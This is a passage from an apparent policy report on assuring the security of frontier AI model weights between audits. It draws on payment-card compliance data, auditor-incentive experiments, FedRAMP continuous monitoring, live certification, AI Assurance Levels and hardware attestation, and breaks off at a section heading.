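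Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* and its earlier editions collect the results of these interim checks. Verizon, which sells such assessments, counts a company as fully compliant if the check finds every applicable control in place. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier validation, but in 2012 only 7.5 per cent were fully compliant at the interim check. The table gives the later figures.

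| Year | Companies fully compliant at the interim check | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 2014 | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Verizon (2015) came closest to measuring what happens after an audit, by comparing companies' successful yearly validations with their next interim checks. Less than a year after passing, only 28.6 per cent were still fully compliant. Verizon (2016) reported that most companies fall out of compliance within three to nine months of their last validation. A customer who relies on an audit report seven and a half months after the audited period does so well into that range.

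The year-to-year changes are less reliable. The 2024 edition combined data from six assessment firms, and Verizon does not know what share of the world's assessments they carried out. Companies that pay for an interim check may be more careful than average, or may expect problems and want an early warning. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, can't settle the matter because it neither enforces compliance nor sees the survey results, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*.

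The sample is also small in some years. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* described a database of about 2,400 assessment reports going back to 2012, but the percentages for 2023 are consistent with a sample of 63 companies, nine of them fully compliant. Even if those 63 were a random sample, the true share of fully compliant companies could plausibly be from 8 to 25 per cent. Verizon suggests that companies were busy that year preparing for a new version of the standard.

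Part of the rise in full compliance in 2020 came from a change in the sample. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) reports that the Asia-Pacific region supplied 23 per cent of the data that year, up from 9.3 per cent, and that 85 per cent of companies there were fully compliant. If those shares of the data are shares of companies, full compliance in the rest of the world rose from about 22 to 31 per cent, and the changed mix of regions accounts for roughly half of the overall rise. The 2016 edition gave full compliance in 2015 as 37.1 per cent, but later editions give it as 48.4 per cent.

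Even so, the fact that a company passed its last audit does not mean it probably still has every control in place. In 2016, the best year in the series, nearly 45 per cent of companies failed the interim check.

However, a control can fail a check without having lapsed since the audit. The yearly assessor may have missed the problem, or the company may have added a system that never met the standard. Either way, someone relying on an old report is trusting a control that doesn't work. More frequent audits help if controls lapse, but if the controls never worked, it helps more to have better auditors.

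### Which controls went missing

Full compliance is a harsh measure, because a company fails if it lacks a single control. If a company had 252 controls and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of being in place, all of them would be in place only about 8 per cent of the time. Companies that failed the interim check in 2023 lacked only about 5 per cent of their controls on average. The same share of RAND's 262 controls for SL3 would be about 13 controls.

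Whether 13 missing controls expose the weights depends on which ones they are. In the 2023 checks, 87.3 per cent of companies met every requirement for restricting card data to people who need it. Only 60.3 per cent met every requirement for logging and monitoring, 57.1 per cent for identifying users, and 47.6 per cent for regular security testing. The table shows some of the controls that assessors found missing, with a comparable failure at an AI company.

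| Card security control | Share of 2023 checks that found it missing | Comparable failure at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of regular vulnerability scans | 38.5% | Nobody notices a new path to the weights |
| Inventory of the systems covered | 27.7% | A copy of the weights sits on a forgotten server |
| Prompt installation of security patches | 24.6% | An attacker uses a flaw that has a known fix |
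| Logs kept for at least a year | 15.4% | Investigators can't tell what an intruder copied |

Management relies on many of these controls when it signs an interim letter. Executives need scans, inventories and logs to tell reliably whether anything has gone wrong since the audit. If the same pattern holds at AI companies, both their defences and their ability to notice lapses weaken between audits, and a clean letter becomes less informative the longer the gap lasts.

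Repairs can also be slow, and Verizon put the average remediation time at 90 days. Companies with a yearly deadline have some reason to wait, and Verizon describes organisations that attend to their controls only near the end of the cycle to get a clean result. Controls at such a company work better on the day of the audit than on most other days, so a reader who assumes that day was typical will be too confident about the rest of the year.

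### Heartland and Target

Two well-known card thefts happened around the time the company involved passed an assessment. Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, passed in April 2008, when hackers had been inside its corporate network for about four months. According to a later US indictment, they had entered around 26 December 2007 by sending database commands through a website (SQL injection). They went on to put malicious software on the payment processing system and steal more than 130 million card numbers.

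An assessor can check that controls are in place without searching for an intruder. Verizon explains that a validation proves only that a company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the sites, devices and systems the assessor sampled. Heartland's attackers began in the corporate network and reached the payment system from there. An AI company could have the same problem if its auditor examined the servers that store the weights but not the office network that engineers use to log in to them.

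The American retailer Target passed its validation in September 2013. In November, thieves got into its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and between 27 November and 15 December they took about 40 million card numbers. Staff of a US Senate committee later concluded that Target had probably failed to isolate its most sensitive systems from the rest of the network. Target also did not act on alerts from its security software. The validation was less than three months old when the theft began, within the period an interim letter usually covers.

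Verizon investigated payment card breaches between 2010 and 2015 and found that assessors had validated the compliance of only about 9 per cent of the breached organisations beforehand, which suggests that validation has some value. None of the breached organisations had every control in place at the time of the breach.

Verizon takes the second finding as evidence that compliance protects companies. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because most companies that had not been breached were also missing a control. Investigators who arrive after a theft also have a strong reason to look for failures. If people treat every breach as proof that the victim was not compliant, no breach can count against the standard. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors in March 2009, after Heartland had disclosed the theft, so a customer who checked the list in 2008 would not have learned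 of the problem in time.

On average, compliance with the standard's 12 main requirements was 42 percentage points lower at breached companies than at companies undergoing interim checks, and compliance with the logging and monitoring requirement was 86 points lower. But most of the breached companies had never validated their compliance, and Verizon had assessed none of them. Companies that hire an assessor may also have larger security budgets and more experienced staff, so the comparison can't show how much the audits themselves helped.

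### When the audited company pays the auditor

The best evidence about auditors' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year, and the factories normally choose and pay the auditor. In 2009, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan and the state's pollution regulator began a two-year experiment involving 473 factories.

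About half of the factories, selected at random, joined a new system in which auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check the reported readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

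Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which suggests that honest audits changed the factories' behaviour as well as the reports.

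The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The results from Gujarat may also not apply to other markets or periods. A large accounting firm with a reputation to lose may resist pressure better than a small environmental laboratory. Still, the result is a serious warning for AI audits, because Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, and its law doesn't require a second auditor to repeat the tests.

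Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the companies they audit. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

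Regulators could apply the Gujarat system to model weights fairly directly. Each developer would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign an accredited firm at random, and a second firm would repeat a few of the tests. But few firms may have the necessary skills, so random assignment would not offer much variety. With each additional firm, more people would also know where the weights are.

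### Allegations about SOC 2 reports

Audit reports may also be unreliable because of how companies prepare for the audit. Delve sells software that helps companies meet security standards. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company produced fake evidence and generated conclusions that auditors then approved without proper examination.

According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the whistleblower alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. If the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real controls or tests.

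Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that does not conduct audits or issue SOC 2 reports. According to IANS Research, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The allegations come from an anonymous source and IANS Research reports them conditionally, so they do not establish that any particular report is false.

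The dispute does identify a weak point in SOC 2 audits. A template is harmless if the customer replaces it with its own records, but an auditor could accept an unreplaced template as a record of work that nobody did. When software collects the evidence and drafts the documents, an auditor can finish quickly without looking at the original systems. If that happens, the report's samples, exceptions and opinion no longer show whether the controls worked, and an interim letter that refers customers back to the report has the same problem.

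Awkward details in an audit report suggest that the auditor did the work. QuesTek's report, for example, includes 917 vulnerabilities that the company fixed late. A report without exceptions may describe a well-run company, but its reader has more reason to ask which records the auditor inspected and whether the auditor took them directly from the company's systems.

### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

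If credentials such as ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports improve security, companies that have them should suffer fewer breaches than similar companies without them. Similar companies are hard to find because those that seek these credentials differ from those that don't.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose careful companies have a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, careless ones have a 10 per cent chance, and a certificate changes neither. If 80 per cent of certified companies are careful but only 40 per cent of uncertified ones are, the annual breach rate will be 3.6 per cent for certified companies and 6.8 per cent for the others. Certification would appear to cut the breach rate almost in half even though it had no effect.

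The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Benjamin Edelman, an economist, found that websites displaying a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. This was probably because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal and TRUSTe did not screen them strictly.

Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson dealt with this problem in a study of American hospitals. Hospitals could attest that they met government standards for electronic health records, which included protecting patients' data. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. This comparison controls for differences between the groups that stay constant over time, but not for other changes that coincide with attestation, such as a new security chief arriving in the same year.

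Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not continue to improve the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. The early rise in accidental breaches could mean that hospitals were noticing incidents they used to miss, which is a problem for any study that counts only detected breaches.

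The finding on malicious insiders is the most troubling for weight security, since an employee with legitimate access may not need to get past any of the controls that keep outsiders away. But the hospital standards were not designed to stop insiders. RAND's SL3 controls explicitly cover them, so an audit against those controls could do more to stop them.

### What kept other industries compliant

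Regulators in other industries have tried to make companies maintain their security between inspections. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four elements on which compliance depends: a capable organisation in charge, clear security requirements, checks on whether companies meet them, and penalties for those that don't. Security gaps were more frequent where one of these was weak.

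The card industry fits this account. It has very detailed requirements and yearly checks, but Verizon found no widespread increase in the share of companies that sustain their compliance, even after 20 years of improvements to the standard and extra guidance. Verizon blames weak commitment from management, poorly designed security programmes and a failure to measure how well they work.

Mitch and colleagues also stress that requirements should match a company's risk and capacity, and that regulators should consult the companies they regulate. An AI developer that thinks a rule is pointless may satisfy the auditor and then ignore it. Engineers who helped write the rule are more likely to follow it during an outage.

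The strictest proposal for AI from Mitch and colleagues is a government scheme that would combine audits with in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, government attempts to break in, and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could impose rising penalties and eventually suspend a company's operations. An industry-led scheme would rely on outside assessors and the threat of losing a certificate. The researchers rate the likelihood of compliance as high for the government scheme and medium to low for the industry one, but the government scheme would also cost companies the most. These ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, not measurements.

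### What carries over to model weights

A frontier AI developer, like a card company, has to keep hundreds of controls working while its systems change, and it would be surprising if all of them held for months. But the card data are not a reliable guide to how often a developer's controls would lapse, because developers may have more money and more skilled security staff, and they also change their systems faster. The figure of 28.6 per cent is only a rough starting point for them.

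Card validations are also more like SOC 2 Type I reports than Type II reports, because an assessor examines the controls over a few days or weeks and a company can prepare for the visit. A good Type II report therefore deserves more confidence than a card validation of the same age.

The results from Gujarat probably transfer better, because the conflict of interest doesn't depend on what the auditor is measuring. The repeated measurements are harder to apply to weight security. A factory that polluted on Monday will often still be polluting on Wednesday, when a second technician arrives. If an access control failed on Monday night and the company restored it by morning, a second auditor could discover the failure only from logs the company had kept intact.

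Breach statistics are the evidence that applies least well to model weights. Criminals profit from stolen card numbers by using them, which lets banks notice the fraud. Visa alerted Heartland to suspicious transactions before Heartland found the intruders. Nobody watches for the use of stolen weights in this way, and an AI company can't cancel them as a bank cancels a card.

There are also too few frontier developers for statistics about theft to be informative. If there were ten, each with a 5 per cent chance of a theft every year, there would still be about a 21 per cent chance that none had a theft in three years. A clean record over that time would be weak evidence that audits work, even if every theft came to light.

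Controls fail often enough between audits that the failure rate can be measured. An AI developer could let an assessor make an unannounced check six months after each audit and publish the share of controls still in place, without naming the ones that had failed. After a few years, customers would have a figure for AI companies comparable to the one card companies have had since 2012.

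## Continuous monitoring and certificates that can lapse

Continuous monitoring uses software to check frequently whether security controls are in place and working. It can check many controls every hour, while an auditor might return once a year. If outsiders could trust the results, they would not have to guess whether the controls described in an old audit report are still in place and still work.

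### From a changed setting to a changed certificate

Suppose an AI company lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that store its weights. The limit is set on a network device, which reports it to a monitoring program every hour. The program compares each report with the approved value. An engineer raises the limit to move some files and forgets to lower it. The next report doesn't match, so the program alerts the security team. The engineer on duty restores the limit and works out how much data left while it was raised. If the company holds a certificate that depends on the limit, the certificate shows a warning until an assessor has reviewed the lapse.

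A reader of the certificate learns of the lapse only at the end of this chain, so an hourly check is of little use if the security team reads its alerts once a week. SP 800-137, NIST's guide to continuous monitoring, uses "continuous" to mean often enough to support decisions about risk, so checks can run at intervals. The interval might be a few minutes for a network limit and a few months for the locks on a data centre.

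Reading a setting shows that a control is in place, but not that it works, since the limit may be set correctly while data leaves by another route. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that federal agencies use, asks for evidence of both. In an example from FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), a provider first verifies that its firewall rules are in place and then validates that the firewall blocks traffic. An AI company could validate its limit by trying to send out 11 gigabytes of meaningless data and seeing whether the transfer stops. Research on continuous certification of cloud services similarly distinguishes watching a service as it runs from testing it with chosen inputs.

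### How FedRAMP 20x monitors cloud services

FedRAMP 20x, the programme's newer path to certification, centres on automated checks. A provider must meet a set of Key Security Indicators, covering areas such as restricting network traffic, managing accounts automatically and logging changes. The checks test for drift from what FedRAMP (2026) calls "the intended and assessed state".

Certificates come in four classes, A to D, each with stricter requirements than the one before. The table combines figures for classes B to D from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) and the certification rules FedRAMP (2026) published at the same time.

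| | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time between checks of machines | 7 days | 3 days | No figure yet |
| Longest time between checks of people and processes | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Automated methods for each indicator | 1 (recommended) | 2 | 4 |
| History of results the provider must supply | Recommended only | 6 months | 18 months |
| Recommended time to reduce the most urgent weaknesses, once evaluated | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
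| Outside assessment | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |

The provider runs the automated checks itself, and the outside assessor still comes only once a year, but the assessor's job changes. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required assessors to test whether the automated checks were effective and complete, whether anyone could tamper with them, and whether they covered every listed system. Assessors could use screenshots only to judge the process that produced them. This approach resembles the "benchmarking" that the PCAOB allows for automated controls.

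A Class C provider that checks an indicator every three days collects about 60 results in six months, while a SOC 2 auditor might examine 25 days from a whole year. The larger set of results helps a customer see how often a control was down, although it comes from the provider's own software.

FedRAMP also requires providers to treat a failure of the detection process as a vulnerability, so a monitoring program that stops reporting must be fixed like any other fault. Providers must treat a written description of a control that no longer matches the system the same way. In an ordinary audit, such a description could stay wrong until the auditor's next visit.

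The last step is the weakest, because a failed check gives the provider a vulnerability to fix but doesn't automatically change the certificate. According to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), providers send agencies a summary report every three months. Class A, the entry level, even accepts a SOC 2 Type II report from the previous 12 months, with a bridge letter if one applies.

FedRAMP limits how old the evidence can be when a provider first applies. The provider must have validated its own package within the previous seven days. For Classes B to D, an outside assessor must also have completed an assessment within the previous three months. If the assessment is older than that, but no more than nine months old, an assessor can update it by reviewing what has changed since. For example, an assessment completed on 31 March would need this update to support an application on 15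 November. A customer of an AI company could ask for a similar update, which would be cheaper than a new audit and more informative than a letter from management.

### How long a lapse lasts before a check finds it

The benefit of frequent checks depends on how good each check is. Suppose that checks take place at a regular interval *T*, that each check has a probability *p* of catching a lapse that is in progress, and that the checks are independent of one another. A lapse begins at a random moment, so the next check comes after *T*/2 on average. The average number of checks needed to catch the lapse is 1/*p*. The first of them comes after *T*/2 and each of the others takes another *T*, so the mean delay is

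*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

| Time between checks | Every check catches the lapse (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 18 months | 9.5 years |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days | 66.5 days |
| 3 days | 1.5 days | 4.5 days | 28.5 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 9.5 hours |

A daily check with only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a lapse each time (*p* = 0.1) still finds it about 19 times sooner on average than a flawless annual audit. This is the best argument for continuous monitoring, and it holds even if the software is much worse than a human auditor at detecting lapses. However, with these daily checks, about 4 per cent of lapses would be undetected after 30 days.

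Software often breaks the assumption of independence, though. A human auditor who overlooks something one year may notice it the next, but a script that can't detect a particular fault today won't detect it tomorrow. Suppose a daily script catches nine of ten kinds of lapse every time and never catches the tenth. Putting *p* = 0.9 into the formula gives a mean delay of about 15 hours, but the company actually finds the nine kinds after 12 hours on average and never finds the tenth. Even running the script every minute wouldn't help it find the tenth, for which *p* is zero.

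A forgotten server and a copy of the weights on a portable drive are both blind spots of this kind, because the monitoring program checks only the machines on its list. Finding them requires a different kind of check rather than more frequent checks, which is presumably why FedRAMP requires two automated methods per indicator for Class C and four for Class D. If each method independently missed a tenth of all lapses, two methods would together miss 1 per cent and four would miss 0.01 per cent. The gain would be very small if all four methods read the same log, because they would all miss whatever it omitted.

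A company can also measure *p*. Its testers could create harmless faults, such as giving an unapproved test account permission to read a dummy weight file, and count how many the monitoring catches. An outside auditor could choose the faults without warning the security team, and customers would learn more from the result than from the number of checks per day.

The formula also assumes that a lapse continues until someone finds it. If a control fails for eight hours and then recovers, a perfect daily check has a one-in-three chance of catching the failure, and a weekly check about one in 20. An insider who knows the schedule can reduce the chance to zero. To catch short lapses, the software has to record every change as it happens, not just check the current state. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) encourage this by asking providers, wherever reasonable, to change machines by redeploying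 them from version-controlled files. An engineer who wants to raise a limit for one night then has to edit a file, and the edit stays in the file's history.

### Matching reviews to the speed of change

Some parts of weight security don't suit hourly checks. Software can't easily assess whether a security chief has enough authority to stop a launch, and the answer rarely changes from day to day. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose three kinds of review, based on how quickly things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture and incident response in depth once or twice a year. Major events, such as a training run, a release or a serious incident, would each trigger a separate review. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, including system configurations, and raise an alert when they departed from what the auditors had certified.

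Weight security doesn't fit neatly into one of the three categories. Brundage and colleagues list a company's security posture among the things that change slowly, but they also want software to watch for configuration drift. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put weight protection in a middle group. They judge that assurance about access controls, logging and monitoring decays faster than assurance about governance but more slowly than assurance about a model's behaviour, which new jailbreaks can quickly undermine.

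Both are plausible if one separates the design of a control from its settings. A company may keep the same rule about who can read the weights for years, while the list of people and AI agents that satisfy the rule changes every day. An annual audit can cover the rule, a review should follow when the company copies the weights to a new site, and software has to monitor the list. In the card industry, most companies fell out of compliance three to nine months after a validation, which suggests that a yearly review of the settings would be too slow.

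Brundage and colleagues also call for live certification, in which certificates change when the facts change. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on and the kinds of change that require a new evaluation. If a condition stopped holding, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed it. Companies would tell auditors about planned changes in advance. Similarly, aviation regulators already require an organisation to seek an amendment if it no longer meets the requirements for its certificate.

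A live certificate for weight security might list the sites that store the weights, the maximum amount of data that can leave each site per day, and the number of people and agents with access. A customer could check the certificate's status on the day of a decision. The customer in the running example, who relies on a report seven and a half months after the audited period, would then know whether any listed condition had failed during those months.

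An airline's certificate can return to normal once a faulty part is repaired, but repairing a control doesn't undo a theft of weights. A certificate for weight security would therefore have to keep a permanent record of each lapse, with an estimate of how much data could have left while the control was down.

### What each AI Assurance Level can detect

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how much of this monitoring they include. The table gives their description of each level, their rough estimate of its cost and when, as of January 2026, they expected it to be ready.

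| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; model access through an API, selected internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | At least several months; samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, staff interviews | Negligence, basic failures of security controls | Problems in systems outside the sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
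| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

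Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they estimated dates for the top two levels, and they called both dates uncertain. The cost estimates are also rough, but the amounts are small for companies that may spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model. Access and technology seem to be bigger obstacles than money.

Certificates that downgrade automatically first appear at AAL-3. An AAL-2 audit includes some continuous monitoring, but the stated purpose of that monitoring is to confirm that the company has deployed the same models the auditors examined. It provides little evidence that a storage system is still secure. Even a developer that reached AAL-2 could therefore leave customers with much the same gap in assurance between audits.

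At AAL-4, auditing is meant to detect broken assumptions before they can cause significant harm. This is very hard to do for weights, because a thief with a fast connection can copy a large model in less than half an hour. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, a small action with large consequences that auditors would struggle to rule out.

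The most concrete progress since January 2026 has come from outside the AI industry. FedRAMP moved 20x from pilots to general rules in June, although its *Propelling Change* (2026) described the Class D pilot as still to come. FedRAMP's detection rules apply from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. These rules protect the cloud services that agencies use, but a developer's training clusters could easily lie outside a certified service.

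Guidance for AI developers still relies on reviews by people. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advise developers to get independent assessments at least annually and after significant changes, such as deploying a new model or a security incident. This covers the slow and the event-triggered parts of the proposal, but a configuration error unconnected to such an event would not trigger an assessment. No frontier developer appears to hold a public certificate for weight security that lapses when a control fails.

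### When the thief is faster than the alert

Even FedRAMP's Class C timetable would be slow for protecting model weights. A perfect check every three days finds a lapse after a day and a half on average. The provider then has a recommended two days, not counting evaluation time, to reduce the most urgent kind of weakness. In those three and a half days, a thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a 2-terabyte model many times over.

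Monitoring works much better alongside a strict limit on outgoing data, because the limit gives an alert time to arrive. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave, the thief gets at most 35 gigabytes in three and a half days, or less than 2 per cent of the model. The limit itself needs the fastest monitoring, because once it fails, every other check may be too late.

The company can also have software cut a connection immediately, without waiting for a person, if the reported setting differs from the approved one. NIST's catalogue has a related control called "fail secure", under which a boundary device that breaks down blocks traffic. FedRAMP includes this control in the yearly assessments of Class C and D services on its older path. With automatic blocking, a false alarm could interrupt a training run or a service with millions of users, and engineers under pressure to keep things running may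 ask for exceptions. Automatic blocking makes most sense on the few connections through which weights could leave quickly.

An alert that arrives after the theft still helps the people who rely on the certificate. They learn within days that the weights may have been stolen, whereas with an annual audit they might have waited more than a year to find out, and a government could start preparing for misuse of the model. A live certificate is therefore more useful for informing outsiders about a theft than for preventing one.

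### Who controls the sensors and who sees the results

The audited company normally owns the machines, writes the monitoring software and employs the people who can switch it off. A company that wanted to deceive its customers could make the software report no problems, and a malicious administrator could do the same without the company's knowledge. Interim letters have a similar problem, but it is more serious here because a steady stream of passing results looks more objective than a letter from an executive.

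Outside assessors can reduce the problem by examining the monitoring as closely as the controls. FedRAMP tells them to review the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to fool the monitoring, and would reward whistleblowers who reveal what it misses. A company can also keep tamper-evident logs and divide the work so that nobody who administers the weight servers can edit the monitoring program. These steps work well against a single insider but less well against a whole company determined to deceive, which is why tampering with the monitoring remains among the things AAL-3 cannot detect.

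Letting outsiders receive the data directly would help, but a thief who could read a detailed feed would learn where the weights are and which defences are down. Brundage and colleagues compare this to arms control, where inspectors need information that the inspected country has good reasons to hide. They suggest vetting auditors and giving each one only part of the picture. They also suggest data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. A data centre could then send out a small, agreed set of facts without letting anyone send commands back through the link.

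The agreed set can be very small. If a monitoring program sent a single yes or no for each of RAND's 262 controls every hour, the feed would total less than 800 bytes a day. Stealing 2 terabytes of weights by hiding them in that feed would take about seven million years. An outside party could compare the answers with the certificate's conditions without learning how any of the controls work.

Even this feed would need protection, because an attacker who saw a single "no" would learn that something is broken. Publishing a downgrade immediately would also alert attackers. The auditor could tell a regulator at once and the public after the repair, or publish a warning that doesn't name the control. With the first option, the public certificate would be out of date for a few days, which is much better than several months.

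### Alarms that people ignore

Frequent checks produce many false alarms. If software checked 262 controls every hour and raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, the security team would receive about 190 false alarms a month. If there were also one real lapse a month, fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms would be real, and a tired engineer might understandably assume that the next one was false. Target and OpenAI both failed to act on genuine warnings.

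A second, different check can filter out many of the false alarms. If two unrelated methods each raised a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, both would do so on the same check only once in a million, or about once every five months in this example. But responding only when both raise an alarm would miss any lapse that only one of them could detect, so the team would still need to look at single alarms, though less urgently.

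Unlike ordinary monitoring, live certification can give ignored alarms a visible consequence. The certificate could show a warning if nobody had resolved an alarm about the weights within, say, four hours. The security team would then have to fix the problem or explain to an auditor why it was harmless. Management might respond by making the alarms less sensitive, so auditors would have to approve changes to the thresholds. Auditors could also publish how long the team typically took to respond, so that customers could see whether anyone was paying attention.

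### Which changes should count

A certificate must lapse after some changes to be worth anything, but if it lapsed after every small change, it would be invalid most of the time. Financial auditors have long experience deciding which errors are large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues note that the AI field has no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification. They also warn auditors against overreacting.

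FedRAMP has had to settle on a working rule. An earlier draft adopted NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", as FedRAMP quotes it. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts such changes into types with different duties:

| Type of change | Examples | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Updating firewall rules, installing ordinary patches, issuing access tokens | None |
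| Adaptive | A major operating system update, adding a model to an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Replacing a critical supplier, moving large amounts of customer data to another data centre | Initial plans at least 30 business days before starting |

In an emergency, the provider may make even a transformative change before notifying agencies. It must record how it classified each change, so FedRAMP can later check whether it chose the more convenient category.

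The rule makes sense for customers' data but would not work for weights. Updating firewall rules counts as routine because providers do it constantly, yet one wrong rule can open a path to the weights. Issuing an access token is also routine, and a token that can read the weight files may be enough to steal them. The examples of transformative changes mostly concern federal customers' data, so a developer that copied its own weights to a new cluster could argue that the change belongs in a lower category.

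A rule for weights could define which changes count by their effect on the weights, regardless of how large or unusual the changes are. A change would count if it put the weights on a machine the auditors had not approved, increased the amount of data that could leave, let someone new read the files, or switched off the logs. Software could apply most of this test automatically. A developer that starts thousands of AI agents a day would still produce too many notices if each new permission counted, so auditors could approve a range of permissions in advance and be notified only of changes outside it.

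A developer and its auditor don't have to wait for the industry to agree on such a rule, because live certification lets them write the conditions into each certificate. But the developer may bargain for lenient conditions. A certificate that allowed 500 people access to the weights would rarely lapse, and might look more reliable than a competitor's that lapsed whenever more than 50 people had access. Customers would need to see the conditions as well as the status, and a regulator or standards body could set minimum conditions for every certificate.

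## Hardware and cryptographic evidence about where weights are

A company that runs its own monitoring software can make it report whatever the company likes. Some safeguards produce evidence that is harder to fake, because a chip signs it or because it must match a record an outsider already holds. Such evidence can be strong for a known copy of the weights, but it is much weaker as evidence that no other copy exists.

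### How a chip unlocks encrypted weights

Encrypting weights on a disk is easy, but a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that can compute on data while it stays encrypted, but it generates only about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take more than 80 minutes. In practice, the weights sit unencrypted in a server's memory, where an administrator or an intruder with the same access could copy them.

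Confidential computing closes off that memory. The processor runs the model in a hardware-protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that even the server's own operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the parts of such a system. For weights, it could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server.
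2. As a machine starts up, a security chip computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software that loads.
3. The chip signs the result. This signed statement is the hardware attestation.
4. The key server checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the approved software, and releases the key only if they match.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the enclave.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a design in which only a small loader program handles unencrypted weights. The rest of the server software, which engineers may change often, can send requests to the loader but can't read the weights it holds. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure build server has signed. An auditor could therefore focus on the loader and the review process, and worry less about changes to the other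 software.

Attestation is also available on demand. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that an Nvidia chip's signed report includes a number the verifier supplies for that request. A company therefore can't answer with an old report. If an audit ended in March, a customer relying on it in November could learn which software a machine had loaded in November.

If the developer runs the key server, it can approve any software or hand over the key. Anthropic wrote that it was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the approved code and run independent key servers. An outside party running the key server would have a record of every machine that had received the key, which is close to a list of the places where anyone could decrypt that encrypted copy. The list would be complete only if nobody had kept a second key or an unencrypted copy.

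### What a valid attestation cannot rule out

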